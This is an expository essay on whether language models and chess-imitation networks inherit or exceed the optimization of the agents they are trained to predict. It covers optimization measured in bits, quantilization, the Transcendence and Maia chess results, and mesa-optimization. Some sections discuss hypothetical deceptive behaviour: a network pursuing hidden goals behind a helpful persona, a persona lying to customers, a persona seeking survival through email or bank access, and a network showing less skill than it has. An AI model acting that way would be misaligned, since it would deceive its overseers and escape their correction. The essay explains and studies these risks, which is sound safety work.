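# Whether imitation models inherit the optimization of the agents they predict

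## Predictors, demonstrators and optimization pressure

An imitation model is a machine-learning system that acquires its behaviour by predicting recorded behaviour. Large language models begin as imitation models, because developers first train a neural network on books, web pages, code and conversations until it predicts well how each document continues. Engineers have used the same method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers from logs of human players and operators. The people in these records had aims, such as winning the game or persuading the reader, and many of them weighed several options before choosing one. The training procedure does not specify any of these aims, but a model that predicts purposeful behaviour accurately also produces purposeful behaviour when someone runs it. AI safety researchers have not settled how much of this purposefulness the model inherits,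 or whether it can pursue a goal more effectively than anyone in its data did.

A predictor is a model trained to assign high probability to what comes next in recorded data. A demonstrator is a person, program or AI system whose behaviour appears in that data.

### Training by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the document. To generate text, the software draws one token from the network's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call a network at this stage a base model. They note that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication, and that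 continuing a speech by Barack Obama takes a model of him.

Behavioural cloning applies the idea to actions. It trains on trajectories, which record a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. The procedure in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) splits the trajectories into pairs of situation and action, feeds them to the network in small batches, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap between predicted and recorded actions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner never has to experiment because the data show it exactly how to behave, an advantage that *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) stresses.

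Both kinds of training commonly minimize a quantity called cross-entropy. In the notation of *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | h)]

where π_θ(a | h) is the probability that a network with parameters θ gave to the action a that the demonstrator took after the history h, and E is the average over the data. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1000 costs about ten. Nothing in the formula refers to winning, or to any other result. The data need not even record who won.

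Under this loss, a network that plays better chess can be a worse predictor. Suppose two players, one strong and one weak, supply equal shares of the data. In a certain position the strong player finds the winning move 90% of the time and the weak player 20%, so the move appears in 55% of the records. A network that gives the move a probability of 55% has an average loss of 0.99 bits. A network that copies the strong player and gives it 90% would win more games, but its average loss is 1.58 bits.

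The example holds more generally because cross-entropy is minimized only at the true frequencies, a property statisticians call strict propriety. One consequence, stated in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), is that a single cloned policy can match every demonstrator only if they all behave identically. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write the best predictor as the average of the demonstrators' policies, (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x), when k demonstrators label every situation equally often. Here f_i(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives output y in situation x. Alongside their chess experiments, they prove that this predictor, sampled without modification, cannot outscore the best single demonstrator. This idealized result assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function.

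In most real data, the demonstrators do not appear equally often in every situation, so the average is weighted. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives each demonstrator a weight proportional to the probability that he or she is the one acting in that situation. Earlier behaviour changes these weights. If the unknown chess player faced a similar choice earlier in the game and found the winning move, the odds are 9 to 2 that this is the strong player, and the predicted probability of a winning move now rises from 55% to 77%. After a long run of strong moves, the weighted average nearly matches the strong player's behaviour. In a language model, a prompt likewise shifts the weighting toward the sort of writer who would have produced that text, so one network can produce many personas. A persona is the character or agent whose behaviour the predictor is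 producing at a given moment.

### Counting selection in bits

To ask whether a persona optimizes as strongly as the person behind it, one needs a measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that counts how small a target somebody hit. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that is at least as good as the outcome achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. He extended the idea from outcomes to plans, and plans are the more useful case here. For a plan x with score U(x), and a plan y drawn at random from some baseline,

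pressure(x) = −log2 P(U(y) ≥ U(x)).

A plan that half of the baseline equals or beats carries one bit of optimization pressure. A one-in-a-million plan carries about twenty.

Suppose a courier sketches 16 delivery routes at random, times them all and drives the fastest. A seventeenth random route would beat the courier's choice with probability 1/17, because each of the 17 is equally likely to be the fastest. Minus log2 of 1/17 is 4.1, so the courier applies about 4 bits of optimization, and each doubling of the number of routes adds roughly one more. The proofs in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) include the general result that the best of n samples has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against a new random sample.

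Suppose a predictor is trained on thousands of the courier's choices, from records that contain only the routes driven and omit the 15 rejected sketches and all the timings. If the predictor reproduces the choices exactly, its routes also beat a random route 16 times in 17 and show the same 4 bits, although the loss did not include driving time. This is inherited pressure, meaning optimization that appears in the output because the predicted agent optimizes. Including couriers who optimize less can weaken it. If half the couriers in the data had driven the first route they sketched, an exact predictor of the mixed group would produce routes that 28% of random routes equal or beat on average, or 1.8 bits.

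The number depends on the baseline. The same choice carries about one bit when measured against the routes that other careful couriers drive, because the measure gives about one bit to any typical member of the baseline. Yudkowsky makes a related point about human judgement: people discount solutions that seem obvious to them, no matter how unlikely chance would be to produce those solutions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, also starts from a default distribution over outcomes, which is the distribution expected if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action.

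A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives a lower figure. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that choosing the best of n moves the distribution by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, that bound is 2.6 bits. Part of the gap arises because a single random plan has a divergence of zero but counts as one bit on Yudkowsky's measure. Neither figure is wrong, but comparisons have to use the same measure throughout.

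A more serious limit is that the measure depends only on the result, not on how it was found. A table of memorized routes scores as many bits as a courier who times the routes, if both give the same answer. When a reader objected that the measure took no account of how hard a space was to search, Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to describe any particular way of searching. Four bits in a predictor's output could therefore come from a network that compared routes internally or from one that learned some shortcut to the same answer.

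### Three sources of pressure

Besides inheriting optimization pressure, a system can gain it when its developers modify the predictor's output or parameters. The simplest tool is temperature, a sampling setting. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. At a lower temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which favours the options that were already most likely. In the two-player chess position, where the model gives the winning move 55% and the alternative 45%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the winning move to 88%, and near 0 the model plays it almost always. This helps only because the most common move is also the good one. If the weak player had supplied most of the data, a low temperature would have made that player's mistake more likely.

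With goal-conditioning, the user asks which action is likely given that the episode ends in success, rather than simply which action comes next. Bayes' rule multiplies each action's probability by its chance of leading to success, then rescales the results. Suppose the model gives the good move a 55% probability, and that move wins 60% of the time while the alternative wins 30%. Conditioning on a win raises the good move's probability to 71%. The actual win rate rises less, from 46.5% to about 51%, because conditioning changes the choice of move but not the opponent's strength.

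Filtering a predictor's outputs also adds optimization pressure. Suppose someone draws 16 routes from the predictor that copies the courier, times them and keeps the fastest. Each route was already equivalent to the best of 16, so the fastest is equivalent to the best of 256. It carries 8 bits of optimization, 4 inherited from the courier and 4 added by the filtering. An observer who saw only the final route could not tell how many bits came from each source.

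Reinforcement learning goes further than any of these because it changes the network itself. Training scores the system's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model. Today's assistants still receive a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their skill at reaching goals therefore comes partly from the agents they imitate and partly from this further training, and their behaviour alone does not show how much was inherited. Base models and small networks trained only on recorded games give cleaner evidence.

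The remaining possibility is that the network itself has a goal that belongs to none of the characters it produces. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe two opposed pictures. In one, the network is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, and plays the helpful assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated person. They are unsure how completely the second picture describes real assistants. In principle, changing the prompt could distinguish the two. If the prompt replaces a character who wants to win with one who wants to lose, optimization pressure inherited from the character should reverse direction, while a goal of the network's own should persist.

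### Why the amount matters

Strong selection tends to lead to rare situations, which nobody has tested. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studied a method that makes the connection between selection and rarity exact. A quantilizer, an idea due to Jessica Taylor, ranks the demonstrated actions by a stated goal and picks at random from the top share q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the demonstrations. With q = 1, the method is plain imitation. With q = 1/16, which is 4 bits of selection, an accident that occurs in one demonstration in a million can occur at most 16 times in a million. At 20 bits, the multiplier exceeds a million, so the guarantee no longer limits how often that accident can occur.

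Carey also ran the comparison in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, the stated goal was to move a car to the right, but the real goal was to reach a finish line, and the reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning scored high on the stated goal and poorly on the real one, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better in one task and slightly worse in the other two.

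Results like these are one reason some researchers regard imitation as comparatively safe. A model that does what people do should cause disasters no more often than people do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a version of this claim for an imitator designed to be cautious. It keeps several candidate models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. Under the theorem, an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs. The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues call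 infeasible in many settings, and its bound is loose.

Ordinary predictors do not query the demonstrator when uncertain. Cross-entropy loss penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but very little for giving a small probability to something they never do. If a network gives a forbidden action a 0.1% probability at each step, its loss rises by about 0.0014 bits per step, yet the action has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand steps. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that reinforcement learning can exploit this small probability. In an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal imitator lacks the evidence to rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take, and a reward can make those actions more likely while incurring only a small penalty for straying from the base model. When they fine-tuned a system built on the language model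 Mixtral-8x7B, they saw the predicted pattern, with results they judged bad though not catastrophic.

That failure becomes serious only with added optimization pressure. The safety of a pure predictor depends on the pressure it inherits, and on how that compares with demonstrator level, meaning the performance of the best single demonstrator in the data on the task in question. The predictor may fall below that level because it averages over weaker people or fails to capture how the best ones choose. If it matches that level, the case for imitation holds roughly as stated, and a model of human records optimizes about as hard as capable humans do. It may also exceed that level, for instance by learning from many demonstrators what makes some stronger than others and then predicting one stronger than any it has seen. Such a predictor could reach situations that no demonstrator reached, even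 though nothing in its training loss rewards reaching them.

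## Why predicting an agent may require modelling its search

A predictor that reproduced the courier's choices exactly would inherit the courier's 4 bits of selection. The example did not show how a network could do this for addresses missing from its records. One answer is that the network would have to work out what the courier would work out. The argument has five steps.

1. Agents with goals produced much of the data. A courier wants to finish early, a chess player wants to win, and a reviewer wants to recommend a product or warn people off it.
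2. What these agents do next depends on what they want, what they believe and what they expect each option to lead to.
3. Memorized actions run out in new situations. A town with 1,000 addresses allows more than 10²³ different sets of ten deliveries, so nearly every working day brings a set that no log contains.
4. In new situations, a predictor can lower its loss by computing what the agent would compute.
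5. When software runs the predictor forward and feeds each predicted action back in, the resulting behaviour pursues the agent's goal.

The courier example quantifies step 4. A predictor that knows the possible routes but ignores driving times must treat them as equally likely. On average, its loss is about 2.6 bits per route higher than that of exact prediction, which is the KL divergence between the best of 16 routes and a random one. Training can remove this extra loss only by making the network's probabilities depend on something that tracks driving time. The loss does not determine what that something is, and most objections to the argument start from this.

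Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a reason to expect real search when situations vary a great deal. In their toy model, training can supply P bits of optimization, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a separate policy. The network performs x bits of search whenever it runs, and building that ability uses up f(x) bits of the training effort. Each situation then receives

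(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Fixed rules have to share the training effort N ways, whereas search applies in full to whatever situation comes up. If each bit of search costs 100 bits of training effort, search pays off once N exceeds 100. The model exaggerates the advantage of search by assuming that rules learned in one situation are useless in all the others, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of its assumptions are questionable. They also expect a penalty on computing time to favour ready-made rules.

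Their paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, but they also suggest that predicting people might require running something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another. They report no experiment on this.

### Evidence that networks model authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes two claims that bear on steps 2 and 5. The paper claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. It also claims that these representations affect the text the model generates, much as a writer's state of mind would.

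Andreas describes a writer with beliefs B and desires D who forms an intention I and produces a text U. The probability of a text is then

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) p(I | B, D) p(U | I),

summed over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. The training data contain only U. A network that infers the other variables from the first half of a document can use them to predict the second half.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a running state, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. The best possible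 accuracy at that point is also about 98% (47 in 48), if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large with no overlap. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

Networks trained on real text gave similar results. In a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues that Andreas reviews, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Li and colleagues edited a network's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the network stopped generating instructions to pour the beaker out. A third study used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful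 "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%.

These experiments support step 2 and show that an inferred aim can steer what a model writes. They do not test the search in step 4, because the encyclopedia's writers list propositions without choosing between plans, and the reviewers have settled opinions before they start writing. Andreas says the findings cover only narrow slices of belief and desire, and doubts that present architectures can carry out the branching search that planning programs use.

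### The simulator and its characters

Step 5 also raises the question of whose goal the behaviour serves. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) answers by distinguishing the simulator from the simulacrum, a distinction it credits to a writer known as Janus, who published it online in 2022. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples from it. A simulacrum, or persona, is a character that exists only while the simulator runs. A flight simulator is a rough comparison because it applies the same equations to a glider and a fighter jet, and those equations have no goal of landing either aircraft.

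On this view, goals belong to the characters, or simulacra, that the model simulates. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and preferences to the extent that the model convincingly plays a character who has them. The model itself, the simulator, has none, "not even simulated versions". It can still do at least as much as all of its simulacra combined, because they depend on it entirely.

Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model prompted to play a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows the reverse. To stay in character, the model has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage. The right lie depends on what each customer would believe, so a fixed list of lies would not be enough. Inherited optimization would look like this in conversation, but the example is hypothetical and does not show how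 a network would find the right lie.

The paper deals with base models, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning. The five steps also don't establish how capable a character can become. Some researchers argue that prediction is not limited by the most capable author in the data, but that claim needs separate support.

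### Predicting without the agent's search

A network may reach the agent's answer by a different method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simple machines that update a state after every input, such as a switch that flips whenever the input is 1. One can find the switch's position after 100 inputs by following all 100 updates, or by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. The second method suits transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because they process all the inputs in parallel through a limited number of layers.

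Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every machine. Memorization cannot explain this, because training covered at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible sequences. A correct prediction is therefore poor evidence that a network followed the same steps as the process it predicts.

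The shortcuts became less accurate when the switch sequences contained an unusual proportion of ones or were longer than those in training, which partly answers the objection. The networks had apparently learned to handle only the totals they had seen. Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to write down each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent states. These networks learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate. If shortcuts for choosing actions behave the same way, a predictor could inherit an agent's full optimization pressure in familiar situations and lose it in unfamiliar ones. The comparison is loose, because tracking a switch does not involve weighing alternatives. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies a related task, leaves open when training favours shortcuts over step-by-step methods.

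Limited computation is a separate obstacle. A transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the author chose the word instantly or after a week's thought. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) attributes systematic failures on multistep tasks to this limit when the model cannot write out intermediate results. Widening the layers is not a practical remedy because, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length before a fixed number of layers could solve a broader class of problems.

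This limit affects long chains of dependent steps more than it affects comparisons. A network could in principle calculate the times of the courier's 16 routes in parallel, then find the fastest in four rounds by comparing routes in pairs and keeping the faster of each pair. A chess player who examines one line and then decides which to examine next is harder to imitate in a single pass, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

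A transformer can do more sequential computation if it writes its steps down, since every new token gives it another pass and a record of its earlier results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the network gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but can solve inherently sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the input. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* cites a proof that T written steps allow a transformer of fixed depth to simulate any logic circuit of size T. These theorems concern what a suitable network could compute. Relating them to trained models remains a central challenge, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A network also can't write its steps down where the data leave no room for them, as in a bare list of chess moves.

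Most writing also omits the reasoning behind it. An essay shows its author's final sentences without the rejected drafts or the reasons for rejecting them. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small language model gains when the missing thoughts are added to its training text. They had GPT-4o-mini insert background knowledge and reasoning into mathematical web pages, then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases.

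The first experiment suggests that a model of this size, unaided, infers little of the reasoning behind finished text, though some of the gain may have come from knowledge that GPT-4o-mini supplied. In a second experiment, the small model wrote the thoughts itself after a little initial supervision, and it improved over at least three rounds. Inferring unrecorded deliberation can still help a predictor, because that deliberation affects what people write.

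The last objection is that a calibrated prediction across many possible authors need not match any one of them. At the start of a document, the best prediction averages over those authors, and an average of their plans may not itself be a plan. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a language model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

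Sampling largely answers this objection, because each sampled step shifts the weighting towards particular authors, as a run of strong moves did for the unknown chess player. A document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so sampling an exact predictor token by token produces each document as often as the authors would. The finished text can be coherent even if the character did not exist at the start. An imperfect predictor, however, may sample the first move of a clever plan without having computed the second, and then have no good way to continue.

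### Three meanings of "contains an optimizer"

Researchers who disagree about whether a predictor contains an optimizer may mean different things. The weakest claim is that its output scores high on some goal. For the courier's predictor, this can be tested simply by timing its routes for new addresses and comparing them with random routes. A good result would not show how the predictor chose the routes, and neither would any measure of optimization in bits. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimization earlier.

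A stronger claim is that the network looks ahead, meaning it represents later steps and uses them to choose the current one. To test this, a researcher could try to read the courier's tenth stop from the network's internal activity before it outputs the first street. That alone would not show that the network looks ahead, because a network can carry information it never uses. The researcher would also have to alter the representation of the tenth stop and check that the first street changes accordingly. The experiments behind Andreas's two claims also combine reading and altering representations, and researchers have reported this kind of evidence for a chess network.

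The strongest claim is that the network searches. To test this, a researcher would look inside the network for at least two candidate routes, each with an estimate of how long it takes. Raising the estimate for the preferred route should make the network switch to the next best. A network that had looked ahead along only one route would have no alternative to switch to. If the network writes out its comparison, the researcher can edit an estimate in the text and see whether the final choice changes to match. If it doesn't, the written comparison probably didn't determine the choice.

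Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities using an objective represented inside them. They add that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer, because tools for inspecting networks are limited and nobody has a general, precise definition. Inherited pressure requires only that the network's output score highly, however the network produces it. The method still matters for predicting how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations, where a shortcut may fail and a search can adapt.

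### A persona's goal and a goal of the network

Even a network that searches may have no goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that performs search a mesa-optimizer, and the goal of that search its mesa-objective. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which for a pure predictor is prediction loss. The mesa-objective need not match the base objective.

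A predictor may search for winning chess moves because the game record suggests a player who wants to win. It represents winning as that player's goal. If the record suggests a careless player, the same network should use its knowledge of the position to predict a blunder. By contrast, a network that itself preferred predictable text might steer every character it played towards repetitive conversation. Ordinary pretraining does not directly reward this steering, because the network's predictions don't change the next token in the training document.

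Low loss does not rule out such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. A network with its own goal could likewise predict well on all its training data and behave differently elsewhere. Reversing a character's wishes in the prompt would expose the goal only if it affected the network's predictions in the situations tested.

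Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a persona's search could become the network's own, because machinery that the network develops for reasoning about other people's optimization might also serve for its own. Shanahan and colleagues reject the picture of a scheming simulator behind the characters, but they argue from how base models work and do not inspect a network. They find only limited reassurance in their conclusion, because a character that wants to survive and has access to email or a bank account could do at least as much harm as a frightened human, even if the network behind it has no goals of its own.

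## Chess models trained on the games of weaker players

Chess allows a direct comparison between a predictor and its demonstrators, because ratings measure both on one scale. Lichess, a free chess site, computes ratings from game results using the Glicko-2 system. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that the mean rating there was 1525 and that 5% of players were below 1000. Under the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points in a match. Zhang and colleagues used Lichess games to test whether a model trained only to predict weak players' moves can play better than all of those players, a result they call transcendence.

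### Averaging and voting

Let R(f) be the average score of a policy f over a fixed set of test situations. A predictor f̂ trained on demonstrators f_1 to f_k transcends them if

R(f̂) > max R(f_i).

An ideal predictor cannot do this at temperature 1, and the proof is short. A policy's expected score is the sum of each action's score times its probability, so a predictor that averages the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their scores:

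R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

If three players find the best move in 50%, 40% and 30% of the test positions, a model that predicts them exactly finds it in 40%, the average of their rates. The proof gives every player equal weight in every position. Zhang and colleagues note that a predictor that weights players unequally might exceed the limit, but leave that case open.

Sampling at a low temperature can escape this limit because it changes the averaged probabilities after training. Sampling at any sufficiently low temperature provably beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the predictor's top choice would. Taking the top choice amounts to a vote in which each player supports the moves they might play.

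Suppose 60% of players in some position find the best move. A model that matches their move frequencies plays it 60% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and every time if it always picks its most likely move. If 60% of players instead make the same mistake, the model always makes that mistake when it picks its most likely move, but avoids it 40% of the time when sampled.

Whether the vote beats the best player also depends on how the 60% is spread across the players. If every player finds the move six times in ten, the vote outplays them all. If 60% of the players always find it and the others never do, the vote only equals the better group in that position. It can still beat everyone over several positions. For example, if three players face three positions and each misses the right move in a different one, every player scores 67%. But in each position, two of the three find the right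 move, so the vote scores 100%.

The best move can be the most likely one in the average even if each player usually misses it. If one player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise loses a rook, and another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise loses a bishop, the average gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%. Choosing the most likely move then gives the best move every time.

### Three models and their ratings

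Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models processed each game as a string of characters in chess notation and predicted the next character. They were never given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

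Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The researchers had rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly that of an average Lichess player. The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its training data. As the proof predicts, the gains appeared only at low temperatures. The paper calls both gains significant, but one passage gives the 1000 model's rating as about 1450, and the error margins in the opponents' ratings also apply to the models' ratings. The 1000 model's gain of 450 to 500 points is therefore more certain than the 1300 model's gain of about 200.

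Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues measured it in 100 games that the 1000 model had played at temperature 0.001. They used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. The low temperature raised that estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move (±0.17), but by more than 5 points in some positions. In one, White had pinned a black rook against the queen, and every move except one lost heavily. A weak player may play reasonably until such a moment and then blunder. If players blunder in different ways, the right move can still be the most common choice, which the model favors at low temperature.

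This explanation requires diversity among the players, so Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Choices varied most in the data capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500, which matches the order of the gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

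The evidence for that account is thin. It rests on three datasets and mostly on openings and endgames, since positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. Variety in the moves also doesn't show that players' errors are independent, because players can choose among several good moves. A rating of 1500 may also be about the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board, in which case better data would not have helped. In a simulation that tests diversity more directly, five artificial experts each labelled data using a differently distorted version of a correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

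### The Maia models

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a program that plays like people and makes the mistakes they make. They trained nine networks to predict human moves, using the network design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Each network, called a Maia, learned from 12 million Lichess games in a different 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. The Maias choose moves without search.

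The main test was move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the human played. The Maia models reached peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched 46%. Four of the five Maia models listed in the paper were most accurate on players one or two rating bands above their training data. Choosing the move that players make most often would have this effect, because it leaves out some individual errors, but stronger players are also easier to predict.

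The public bot maia1 is also rated above the 1100-rated players its model was trained on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its blitz rating as 1487. Its Lichess profile page showed a rating of 1582 during a classical game and, at another time, 1459 during a blitz game. Lichess' announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compares playing this model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. According to the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the models always play the same move in a given position, as a program does at temperature 0.

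Voting may not explain the whole gain of roughly 350 to 480 points. The training data exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds left, when people blunder more often. The bots also use prepared openings, and their ratings depend on who chooses to play them. Running the same bot at temperature 1 would show how much of the gain comes from taking the top choice.

According to the announcement, every Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on, including the one trained on 1900-rated players. This is evidence against the idea that players above 1500 are too similar for voting to help. But the comparison with the 1500 model is imperfect, because Maia takes the board position as input and is trained on a narrow rating band.

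A model that picks the most likely human move still reproduces some human mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to tell, from the board alone, whether more than 10% of the players who reached a common position had blundered there. It was right 76.9% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Errors therefore cluster in certain positions, though this does not show that most players there choose the same bad move. Maia's predictions are more direct evidence. Its top choice matched human blunders more often than Leela's did, and in each match the blunder was the move to which Maia gave the highest probability.

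Players of equal strength also differ in their lasting habits. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that adapting Maia to individual players with 10,000 recorded games each raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.5% to 57.8%. Some of these habits are errors that a majority vote among players would remove, and others are harmless preferences.

Move-matching accuracy favors models that always pick the most common move. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, a model that always picks the first matches 60% of them, while a model that reproduces the true frequencies matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the measure for missing the variability of human choices. A high score shows that a model can identify the most common move, but it is weak evidence that the model gives the other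 moves their proper probabilities.

### Later Maia models and hidden knowledge

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which reads the whole game so far. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all these models on 884,049 positions. The original Maia network nearest to each player's rating matched 51.6% of the players' moves, Maia-2 matched 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%, each with a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

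Much of the progress came from using earlier moves, which can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. In *Otter* (2026), a model given only the current position matched 47.6% of moves, and the full model, which also used the game's history and timing, matched 55.2%.

Explicit search helped much less. It raised Allie's accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, and adding a small tree search to the original Maia lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Human players do look ahead, so the networks may already capture the usual results of looking ahead without a separate search, at least for ordinary players. *Matilda* (2026) adds search to Maia-3's predictions to model players above 2500.

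A model that takes a rating as input can also contain more chess knowledge than the player it imitates. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the output layer, with the best moves as targets, then raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions of the same kind.

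Imitating a weak player thus did not erase the network's knowledge of the position. The result does not show that the original network calculates the best move and then discards it, because the retraining gave the network new instruction and the test used only positions that Maia-2 can solve at a high rating. Maia-2 could learn this knowledge from its training data, which include games by players rated 2000 and above. The network was therefore capable of better play than its weak persona showed, but it did not exceed its data.

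Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line from 0 to 5000, so a user could request a level that no human has reached. Move-matching could not test the resulting play, because there are no human games at that level.

### Selecting and combining skills

Voting works when many people answer the same question and make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform every demonstrator. In "skill selection", the model draws on whichever demonstrator knows the subject. In "skill generalization", it combines pieces of knowledge that no single demonstrator has all of.

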